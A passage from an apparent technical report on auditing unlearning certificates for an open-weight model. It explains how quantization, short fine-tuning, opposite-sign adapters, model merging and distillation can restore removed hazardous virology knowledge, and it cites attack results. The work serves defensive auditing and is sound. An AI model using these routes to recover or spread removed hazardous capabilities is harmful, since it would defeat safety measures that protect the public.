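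Their measurements show that the formula is also only a rough guide. They compared Llama 2 7B before and after it had unlearned a set of news articles. About 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003. At 8 bits, the step was 0.0167, so the formula predicts that at most 0.18% of stored values would differ, but they measured 0.81%.

At 4 bits, almost all stored values were the same. However, that calculation used one range for the entire model, so a few extreme weights stretched the step to 0.268, 25 times the step in the example above. Formats such as GGUF choose a scale for each small block of weights, which usually gives much finer steps. Even with a separate range for each tensor, 99.94% of the values were unchanged.

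QUAIL adds a penalty during unlearning that is meant to force larger weight changes. The penalty applies if the model's scores for possible next tokens differ from the original model's by less than 0.5. But a score can change a lot without any single weight changing much. For example, 5,000 weights that each change by 0.0001 can together move a score by 0.5 if their effects all add up, and rounding can still erase most of those changes.

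### Results from 2026

Two of the 2026 papers give enough detail to compare the removed knowledge with the model's other abilities before and after quantization. Both used Llama 2 7B and MUSE. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones for questions about the text it should forget and the text it should keep. The first three rows come from Mishra and Mehreen, and the others from *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026).

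| Model | Forget, 16-bit | Forget, 4-bit | Keep, 16-bit | Keep, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 64.4 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| News, gradient ascent with a retain set | 24.3 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| News, QUAIL's best setting at 4 bits | 20.5 | 47.4 | 12.7 | 45.6 |
| Books, original | 47.1 | 36.4 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
| Books, gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, gradient ascent tied to the original on retained text | 34.6 | 23.6 | 62.1 | 44.1 |
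| Books, same method with an adapter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 50.3 |

In the second row, quantization brought the score for the forgotten news most of the way back to the original model's. But the 16-bit version had also lost almost everything it was supposed to keep, and quantization restored that too, so the low score at 16 bits came mostly from damage to the whole model. Similar damage explains why the score for plain gradient ascent on the books stayed at zero after quantization. That model could no longer answer anything.

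QUAIL claims in its abstract that its method preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but its results on news don't support this. None of its ten settings did noticeably better than ordinary gradient ascent with a retain set, and some had hardly removed the knowledge even at 16 bits.

Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter, which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two small matrices. This allows a much higher learning rate, which they expect to produce changes large enough to survive rounding. They then merge the adapter into the weights and quantize the result. In the last row of the table, the quantized model did not regain its knowledge of the forgotten books, and it kept most of its other knowledge.

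This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the adapter prevented recovery. The same method without an adapter had removed much less at 16 bits, and its score for the forgotten books also fell at 4 bits. On news, none of the four adapter versions removed much at 16 bits. Their lowest score for the forgotten articles was 48.3, compared with 63.7 for the original model.

The merging step matters for a certificate because, if the developer publishes the adapter as a separate file, anyone can leave it out and run the original model with its virology knowledge intact.

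*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the invented case because it also tests the removal of hazardous knowledge. Its method finds the layers that contribute most to storing knowledge and changes only some of the weights in them. It pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted text away from its original state and filters out changes that would disturb retained knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 59.6% to 29.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. The general knowledge score fell from 63.3% to 60.6%.

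Those scores are for the model before quantization. Fang and colleagues also report no evident recovery at 8 or 4 bits, but they don't name the benchmark in their summary of that test. They used books and news for the two other attacks in the same robustness analysis. An auditor should ask for 4-bit scores on hazardous biology before relying on this result.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes another recent method, which saves computation by stopping early. At each position in the forget set, it compares the model's score for the original next token with its scores for the most likely alternatives. Training stops once the original token no longer dominates at enough positions. On a benchmark of invented biographies, this took 88 seconds, while the other methods took 305 to 983 seconds.

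The main experiments, on biographies, news and books, don't include quantized models. A method that stops as soon as it meets its target may leave little margin for rounding errors, so some caution is reasonable. As a quick check, the auditor could reuse the stopping rule and count how often the original token dominates in the 4-bit copy. A good result would still not be enough, since Di Gennaro and colleagues note that their mathematical bound covers exact wording and not paraphrases.

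### Testing each format

Quantization is also a way to attack the certified checkpoint. If its weights are public, anyone can download them and make a 4-bit copy with free software. The auditor should test common 8-bit and 4-bit versions before signing the certificate, even if the developer plans to offer only 16-bit files.

The formats that the developer does offer, including any fixed-point version for cryptographic proofs, each need their own test. There can be many of them, since one repository in the re-derivation trial offered 23 quantized types of the same model. For each format, the auditor can proceed as follows:

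1. Re-derive the file from the certified checkpoint, or make it directly, and record the digests of its tensors.
2. Quantize the original model in exactly the same way, with the developer's supervision if its weights are secret.
3. Give both quantized models the removal tests from the original audit, including questions that call for written answers.
4. Repeat the relearning test on the quantized certified model, because an attacker can train an adapter on a 4-bit model too.
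5. Compare the two models on unrelated subjects, to rule out a low virology score caused by general damage.
6. Apply a pass mark that was fixed before the tests.

The second step is needed because quantization alone can lower a model's scores. On the Harry Potter questions, Abitante and colleagues measured 47.1 for the original model at 16 bits and 36.4 at 4 bits, although nobody had tried to remove anything. Comparing a 4-bit unlearned model with the 16-bit original would make the removal look better than it is. A fairer measure is the recovered share

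R = (c − g) / (o − g)

where c is the quantized certified model's score, o is the quantized original's and g is the score from guessing. For the invented model, the results on four-option virology questions might look like this:

| Format | Original model | Certified model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 60% | 26% | 3% |
| 8-bit | 59% | 27% | 6% |
| 4-bit | 57% | 41% | 50% |

With 868 questions, the standard error of a score near 26% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the small increase at 8 bits could easily be chance, but the increase at 4 bits could not. In this example, the auditor could add the 8-bit file to the certificate if it also passed the other tests, but would have to reject the 4-bit file even if re-deriving it gave an exact match.

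A pass for one 4-bit file doesn't cover every file with the same label. Two publishers can use different recipes, and one may keep more bits for the tensors that unlearning changed. This could matter especially for methods such as KUDA, which changes only a few layers. A different calibration file can also change how the converter rounds the same weights.

### Reduced precision at serving time

A host can also lower the precision without creating a new file, by rounding the 16-bit weights while loading them, so checks on the stored files don't reveal the change. Mishra and Mehreen used bitsandbytes, which normally works this way, for one of their quantization methods.

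The auditor should test this kind of model as it runs, with the host's software version, options and type of GPU. If that software can save the rounded weights, the auditor can record their tensor digests as for any other format. Otherwise, the certificate has to specify the complete configuration, and the host has to show that it used that configuration, for example by including the options in the enclave's measurements.

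Other quantization options leave the weights alone and round the intermediate values, or the stored values for earlier tokens, to 8 bits. These options don't erase the weight changes that removed the knowledge, so there is less reason to expect it to return. They still change the computation, and the auditor can check them with the same questions.

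## Deciding whether a fine-tuned version is covered

In the invented case, one modifier fine-tunes the certified model on customer-service transcripts. The transcripts contain no virology, but the fine-tuned model may still answer virology questions, because further training can bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. Before extending the certificate to this model, an auditor needs to know what data the modifier used, how long the training ran, and how such training affects the certified checkpoint.

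### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning produces a new 16 GB checkpoint. A low-rank adapter is much smaller. Its two thin matrices, B and A, modify a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + s·BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. The number s scales the adapter's effect.

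A host can also keep one copy of the certified weights in GPU memory and attach a different adapter for each request. Digests of those weights don't show that an adapter is attached. Apart from rounding, the resulting model is the same as one with the adapter merged in, so results for merged adapters also apply to it.

A small adapter can undo the entire removal. If the developer removed the knowledge by training an adapter and merging it, as Abitante and colleagues did, a second adapter with the opposite sign restores the original model almost exactly. The auditor should therefore treat every adapter as a separate derivative, identified by its own digest, the value of s and the digest of the base weights. Some hosts may load two adapters at once. The certificate should exclude combinations that the auditor hasn't tested, because a pair can behave differently from either adapter alone, and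 ten adapters make 45 pairs.

### Taught, released or returned

A fine-tuned model can acquire the removed knowledge in three ways:

| How the knowledge appears | Example of training data | Does it count against the original removal? |
|---|---|---|
| The data teaches it anew | Papers that contain the removed virology | No |
| Related data releases what remained in the weights | Ordinary biology papers | Yes |
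| It returns after unrelated training | Customer-service transcripts | Yes |

The auditor should refuse to cover the fine-tuned model in all three cases, because it has the hazardous knowledge. Only the last two cases also cast doubt on the original checkpoint's certificate. Any model that can learn can be taught virology, so no removal method could pass a test that counted newly taught knowledge as a failure.

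*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives an example of teaching. These models predict the properties of proteins, and the filtered version, with 3 billion weights, was trained on less viral data. The rank correlation for its predictions on viral proteins, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. Training on the withheld data closed the gap. Fine-tuning both models on a mixture of viral and other measurements left a gap of 0.063.

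Fine-tuning can teach a model removed facts again or restore its access to facts still in its weights. To tell these apart, an auditor can train the model on some of the removed facts and ask about others that don't follow from them. If the model answers correctly about the other facts, they must have been in the weights already. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used this approach and recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. That figure is for facts learned in pretraining and unlearning methods that left the models' other abilities largely intact.

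Fine-tuning an unlearned model on one subject can restore its knowledge of another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on hazardous biology also restored a model's knowledge of cyberattacks. An auditor who certifies the removal of several subjects should test all of them after the model is fine-tuned on any one.

### How quickly unlearned models recover

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight checkpoints for each method. They added one public model, for a total of 65, and tried to recover the knowledge from each model in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

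The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the best checkpoint from four of the methods. The last column is a conversation score out of 1, measured before any attack.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activity | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
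| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR, which its developers designed to resist tampering, resisted this retraining best, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same two patterns on Llama 3.1 8B. Relearning raised the accuracy of models unlearned with RMU by 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, while some other models recovered little because their general abilities had already collapsed.

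Newer methods haven't clearly solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, the best of the eight methods compared, but reports that it is still weakened by one pass of training on the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* made a fairer comparison, between models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, and found that its method still reduced how much they regained.

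Independent tests have often contradicted developers' claims of resistance. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other teams attacked them. An auditor should therefore design the relearning test without the developer's help. Few developers publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

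Relearning tests are useful even if the developer never publishes the weights. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack that Che and colleagues tried. It also recovered at least as much as secret prompt attacks from UK AISI in 60 of the 65. An inventive prompt is therefore less likely to extract the knowledge from a model that passes a relearning test.

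### Training on unrelated text

The evidence is mixed on whether harmless fine-tuning restores removed knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. In *Beyond Forgetting*, by contrast, fine-tuning on a small number of unrelated samples did not restore what RMU-like methods had removed. The amount of training and the removal method may each explain part of the difference.

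A rough calculation shows why so little training can matter. Adam, a common training algorithm, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002. In Mishra and Mehreen's study of Llama 2 7B, unlearning changed the weights by only 0.00003 on average. Two steps could undo a change of that size if both moved the weight back toward its original value. Training on unrelated text mostly pushes weights in other directions, but over thousands of steps it could still disturb such a small change.

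*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) traces one way this happens in a simpler kind of model, a knowledge-graph embedding. This model stores a list of numbers for each person or thing and uses them to predict whether a stated fact is true. To remove one fact about a person, an unlearning method changes that person's numbers, which also damages true facts about them. Later training on true facts repairs the damage by moving the numbers back, and the forgotten fact returns. Language models don't store facts so neatly, but their facts also share weights, so later training could plausibly bring back forgotten facts in a similar way.

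*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies sentence structure as a hidden reason that removed knowledge returns. If that is right, fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers structured like the removed ones could be riskier than their subject suggests.

### Models that never learned the material

The strongest evidence of durable removal comes from models whose developers filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-weight models on papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights, and two used adapters. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the circuit-breaking models did. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

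But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a passage that contained the answer, none of their defences held, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. They also trained filtered models on false biology documents, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the documents taught them to guess better. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore does not always mean that a model has recovered knowledge.

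Two further studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much training on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, a model filtered this way needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

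In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and used some of them throughout training to make medical text less likely, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary steps. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
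| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and pushing away from medicine | 2.09 million |

The last method needed about 20 times as much training as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training tokens, and every method eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from scratch only once, and none had more than about a billion weights.

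Filtering looks far weaker here than in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, where models resisted 305 million tokens of training. The main reason is probably that the two results use different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning the answers to specific questions about pathogens. A certificate that states how much training a model resists therefore has to name the test as well.

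*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also checked whether weaker general knowledge could explain its results. Models made with its method, SGTM, took as many steps to recover the removed knowledge as strictly filtered models, but they were slightly worse at general knowledge, which might have slowed their learning. The researchers repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM models still resisted at least as well.

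### The never-trained reference

If an unlearned model answers virology questions after fine-tuning, the score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the weights. The auditor needs a reference model that never learned the material and has had exactly the same fine-tuning. Faster recovery than the reference suggests that some of the knowledge remained. Fazel and colleagues express this as

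L = (c₁ − c₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

where c₀ and c₁ are the unlearned model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and r₀ and r₁ are the reference's. For the certified model, three runs might give these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Certified model | Reference | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous virology | 26% → 48% | 26% → 45% | 3 points |
| Ordinary biology | 26% → 44% | 26% → 29% | 15 points |
| Customer-service transcripts | 26% → 27% | 26% → 26% | 1 point |

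The first run raised the score most, but almost all of the gain came from teaching. The second run shows that the removal left some knowledge behind. With 868 questions and independent errors, the standard error of L is about 3 points, so the other two values could be due to chance.

Fazel and colleagues found that their reference model regained some deleted facts by inferring them from the remaining ones. But they also cite a study in which a language model retrained without facts about fictitious authors regained none of them from harmless fine-tuning.

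An unlearned model can also recover more slowly than the reference. *UNO* (2025) tested image-generation models after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten material than the reference on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Slow recovery on one subject is therefore weak evidence that a model will recover slowly on another.

An auditor can compare scores after a fixed amount of training, as in the table above, or the amount of training needed to reach a fixed score. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure of the second kind, which can distinguish two models that end up with the same score.

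Using a pair of small models would cost less than retraining the invented model to get an exact reference, but it would make the removal look stronger than it is. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the removed knowledge. The relative amount needed falls more steeply with model size for RMU than for filtering.

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues published are close to the certified model in size, but they were trained on only 550 billion tokens. The certified model might learn faster simply because it was trained on more data. The auditor can estimate this effect by teaching the certified model harmless virology findings published after its training data was collected. If it regains removed facts much faster than it learns equally difficult new ones, the removed facts were probably still in the weights.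 Both substitutes are rough, so the certificate should specify which one the auditor used.

### A tested envelope

An auditor can offer a weaker promise than that no fine-tuning will ever bring the knowledge back, which no auditor can guarantee. This weaker promise is a tested envelope, a set of limits on the data and training within which the auditor ran tests and recovery stayed below a stated level. Unlike the compute thresholds in some laws, the envelope limits the kind of data as well as the amount of training.

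For the certified model, the auditor might set the highest acceptable recovered share at 10% before testing. This is the measure from the quantization tests, with the original model fine-tuned on the same data for comparison. The results might be as follows, with a learning rate of at most 0.00002 in every run:

| Data | Tokens | Steps | Highest recovered share | In the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
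| General web text | 98 million | 3,000 | 9% | Yes |
| Customer-service transcripts | 98 million | 3,000 | 6% | Yes |
| Ordinary biology | 3.3 million | 100 | 54% | No |

Tokens, steps and learning rate each need a limit because a modifier can train intensively on a little text or lightly on a lot. The certificate should also state whether the runs changed all the weights or trained adapters, and list the adapter sizes. The limits apply to all training since the certified checkpoint. If one modifier trains for 2,000 steps and a second continues from that model for another 2,000, the final model is outside the limits even though each modifier stayed within them.

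The number of test runs limits how much confidence a pass deserves. If the auditor tests 20 datasets drawn at random from those that modifiers actually use and none fails, the formula for sampling logged answers gives 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such datasets would fail. With 59 datasets, the figure is 5%. Running 59 tests of 98 million tokens each would take about 650 GPU-hours, judging by the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed for 305 million tokens. That is a small amount of compute for a developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens.

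### Whether to extend coverage automatically

The main argument for automatic coverage is that a popular open model can have far more fine-tuned versions than an auditor could ever examine. Many of them differ from the original only in tone or format. If every version needed a full audit, few would get one, and the certificate would not cover most of the models people use.

The case for coverage is strongest if the auditor has tested the envelope with the hazardous material itself. A model that resists training on 300 million tokens of dangerous biology is unlikely to recover that knowledge from customer-service transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues also found that mixing harmless text into the hazardous text didn't make their attacks stronger. But most models that pass this test had hazardous material filtered out of their training data. The invented developer used unlearning instead, so its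 envelope would probably have to be based on tests with harmless data.

One objection is that a modifier's data may not resemble anything the auditor tested. "Customer-service transcripts" could come from a furniture shop or from a laboratory equipment company, whose transcripts could contain a lot of biology. The results on cyber knowledge and syntax suggest that even careful labels may miss what matters. Che and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning and fine-tuning on biology formed separate groups in their comparison of attacks, so resistance to one only imperfectly predicts resistance to the other.

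The objection is strong enough to rule out automatic coverage for an unlearned model, but the envelope can still help decide how much testing a fine-tuned version needs. A version inside it could qualify after a short retest, while one outside it would need all the removal tests. Automatic coverage within narrow limits is easier to defend for a filtered model that has withstood long training on the hazardous material, provided the modifier's data doesn't teach the subject.

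### What a modifier submits for a short retest

The modifier in the invented case would send the auditor:

1. The digest of the certified checkpoint and the new weights or adapter, with its scale.
2. The training data, or a detailed description if the data is confidential, and the number of tokens of each kind.
3. The number of steps, the batch size, the learning rate over time, and whether all the weights changed.
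4. A list of any earlier fine-tuning between the certified checkpoint and the version the modifier started from.
5. The results of a keyword search for the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms would be a cheap starting point.

The auditor also needs evidence that the declared training really produced the submitted weights, which is a question of the model's descent.

In the retest, the auditor first asks the new model and the certified checkpoint the removal questions under the same conditions. The auditor then trains both briefly on related material and compares how fast they recover the removed knowledge. Training for 16 steps with 128 examples, as in Che and colleagues' tests, would take little time. If the new model recovers much faster, the fine-tuning has weakened the removal, even if both models scored the same on the questions. This comparison is informative only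 if the certified checkpoint withstands those 16 steps, which many unlearned models would not.

A measure of residual knowledge inside the model could help the auditor decide which versions need a closer look. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* found that such a measure rose with the success of attacks in models with up to 7 billion weights, and proposed using it as a lightweight warning. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, the statistical test that best detected whether a model had seen the material was less reliable after relearning or quantization, while BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was the most reliable overall. The auditor should therefore use more than one measure, along with a general knowledge test.

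## Deciding whether a merged or distilled version is covered

A fine-tuned model has one parent, but the merged model in the invented case has at least two. The distilled model learned from the certified model's answers and perhaps from other models and documents. An auditor can't determine whether either model lacks the virology knowledge just from knowing that the certified checkpoint was one of its sources.

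### Merging as arithmetic on related weights

Averaging two models' weights is the simplest way to merge them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this typically works only if the models shared the early part of their training, or if someone rearranges one model's weights to line up with the other's. Models that started from different random weights may do similar calculations with their internal units in a different order. Averaging them then combines unrelated weights, and the result is often much worse than either original model.

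A merging partner for the certified model will therefore usually descend from the same original. Suppose the developer had published the original weights before anyone noticed the virology problem, and someone fine-tuned them for legal work. Let O be the original weights, u the change that unlearning made and f the change from the legal fine-tuning. The certified checkpoint is O + u and the legal model is O + f, so their average is

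((O + u) + (O + f)) / 2 = O + u/2 + f/2

Averaging the certified checkpoint's weights with those of a legal model fine-tuned from the original halves the change made by unlearning. For example, if a weight is 0.0301 in the original, 0.0302 in the certified checkpoint and 0.0331 in the legal model, the merged weight is 0.03165. Fine-tuning accounts for 0.0015 of the shift from the original, and unlearning for only 0.00005.

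The result depends on which checkpoint the partner model branched from. In this table, g is the change in a model fine-tuned from the certified checkpoint.

| What the modifier averages with the certified checkpoint | Result | Removal change left |
|---|---|---|
| The original | O + u/2 | Half |
| A fine-tune of the original | O + u/2 + f/2 | Half |
| Two fine-tunes of the original | O + u/3 + f₁/3 + f₂/3 | A third |
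| A fine-tune of the certified checkpoint | O + u + g/2 | All |

The last merge keeps the whole removal change, but g could still undo part of it, for instance if the partner's training data included virology papers.

Someone modifying a certified model can have an honest reason to merge it with the original. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a fine-tuned model with its base as a common way to recover general skills that fine-tuning damaged. Someone who finds the certified model weak at ordinary biology might do the same, and restore hazardous knowledge as well.

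Other merging methods treat the removal change differently. One adds the changes in full, giving O + u + f, so all of u remains. TIES, another popular method, drops the smaller changes from each model and resolves conflicts where models change a weight in opposite directions, so parts of u can disappear. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the change made by safety training from a model can recover an unsafe version, much as an adapter with the opposite sign can undo the removal.

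### Half the change is not half the removal

Averaging an unlearned model's weights with the original's can easily undo a removal that only just passes its test. Consider a multiple-choice question on which the original model scores the correct answer 4 points above its closest rival. If unlearning lowers that lead to −1, the unlearned model gets the question wrong. A model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, but even if the lead did, it would be 1.5 halfway between the two models, and the averaged model would get the question right. If unlearning had instead lowered the lead to −6, the halfway value would be −1 and the averaged model would still be wrong.

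Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *FIRM*, although they were studying something else. In their set-up, several organisations hold the data to be forgotten, and each trains an adapter on its own share. A server merges the adapters and multiplies the combined change by a chosen scale. Halving the scale gives exactly the same weights as averaging the unlearned model with the original. The table compares scores at full and half scale for their method (FIRM) and an earlier one (FULM). The biology and cybersecurity rows show accuracy on WMDP, and the other rows show how closely the answers overlap with the correct text.

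| Material to forget, method | Original | Full change | Half change | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, FULM | 63.1 | 28.2 | 59.2 | 11% |
| Hazardous biology, FIRM | 63.1 | 32.6 | 58.0 | 17% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, FULM | 40.1 | 26.2 | 39.0 | 8% |
| Invented authors, FULM | 96.7 | 51.8 | 71.9 | 55% |
| Harry Potter, FIRM | 50.6 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 48% |
| Harry Potter, FULM | 50.6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 89% |

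On hazardous biology, keeping half of the unlearning change preserved almost none of the removal. Reducing FIRM's change by only a sixth raised the biology score from 32.6 to 42.4. But with FULM on Harry Potter, half the change was nearly enough to remove the knowledge. The tests on hazardous subjects and on books also used different models and unlearning methods, so the subject may not explain the difference.

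These results should be applied to the invented case with some caution. The full-strength changes had damaged the models. FULM's biology version, for example, fell from 54.5% to 35.7% on general knowledge, so some of the recovery in the table is repair of general damage. The adapters for the hazardous subjects were also trained on WMDP's own questions, and an auditor would not accept that as a test of removal.

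The experiments also show that protecting other skills during a merge can weaken the removal. FIRM has an optional step that shrinks changes to weights that matter for retained knowledge. In one comparison, this step raised the model's score on general knowledge from 48.2% to 51.7% and its score on hazardous biology from 43.0% to 49.7%.

### Merges with a fine-tuned partner

There is little direct evidence on the central case, a merge between an unlearned model and a fine-tune of its original, and related experiments point in different directions. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that averaging two models rapidly degrades knowledge that only one of them holds. By the same logic, merging the certified checkpoint with the legal model should make the removal fade, because only the certified checkpoint has that change, while the virology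 is in O, which both parents share. The finding is more reassuring if the partner learned its virology during its own fine-tuning, because that knowledge is part of f, which only the partner has.

Work on safety training gives another comparison, though an indirect one, because it teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful answers, which is different from not knowing them. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues reported that common merging methods pass on a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its skills. *AlignMerge* (2025) found a small but important set of failures when models were merged without regard to safety. A safe parent can also improve a merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialised models safer by combining the change from specialist training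 with the change from safety training.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in varying proportions. Safety scores for toxic text fell toward the base models' level, while WMDP scores stayed flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The flat scores provide little evidence about whether knowledge removal survives merging, because instruction tuning had not removed the hazardous knowledge.

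The paper also argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public. That is a reasonable point about the overall danger to society, and it would apply to the invented case if the original were already online. But it doesn't affect whether the certificate is true of the merged model, and people who rely on the certificate want to know what that model contains.

### Two parents that both lack the knowledge

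Merging two unlearned models seems safer. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combined two complementary unlearned models to balance forgetting against preserving other knowledge. However, *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard merging methods balance these goals poorly when applied directly to unlearning.

Two clean parents can even produce a merged model that has some of the knowledge. Suppose a fact has to pass through two steps inside the model, with strengths a and b, and reaches the output with strength a × b. In the original, both are 1. One developer removes the fact by setting a to 0, and another by setting b to 0:

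| Model | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First unlearned model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second unlearned model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two unlearned models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Real models are far more complicated, so this shows only that recovery is possible. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looks for an optimised curve between two unlearned versions of a model along which the forgotten material stays forgotten and other knowledge stays intact. An ordinary merge follows an unoptimised straight line, so the auditor has to test the merged model even if all its parents have certificates.

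An auditor with supervised access to the original model can measure in advance how much dilution the certified checkpoint tolerates. The auditor would test the weights O + k·u, where O is the original weights and u is the change made by the removal, at several values of k between 0 and 1, and record the lowest k at which the removal still passes. If that limit were 0.9, the auditor could reject an equal average of the checkpoint with any fine-tune of the original, because averaging reduces k to 0.5, unless the modifier showed a reason to expect better. A merge above the limit would still need a test, because the other model's own changes also affect the result.

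### How distillation passes on behaviour

In distillation, the student can train on text from the model it imitates, known as the teacher, or it can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information, and anyone who has downloaded the certified weights can compute them. A common measure of the mismatch is

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

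where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, D is about 0.19. Training pushes D toward 0, where the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Two models can give the same outputs and still contain different knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with a 100-million-weight model trained on English and Korean, where Korean was the knowledge to remove. The teacher was a model of the same design trained only on English. The researchers trained two students to match its outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both matched it almost perfectly on both languages.

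The team then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A second experiment, which aimed to remove knowledge of multiplication and division from a model of 300 million weights, had the same outcome.

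The student's initial weights therefore matter as much as its teacher. If the modifier in the invented case starts from a pretrained model that contains virology knowledge, distillation may train it to answer like the certified model without removing that knowledge.

### Distillation after unlearning

Distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised student can make the removal harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues unlearned the bilingual model with three standard methods, each of which left knowledge that further training could quickly restore. They then trained a randomly initialised student on each unlearned model's output probabilities. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen the forgotten material. The training text included Korean, but the student learned the teacher's poor predictions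 for that text rather than the text itself.

The quality of the teacher still affected how well the student resisted relearning. In the arithmetic test, the best teacher got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. Another teacher scored 62% and 6.8%. Its student resisted relearning less well than the best teacher's student, but better than its own teacher.

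Training a blank student took as many steps as training the original model. To save some of that computation, Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)·θ + αβ·N

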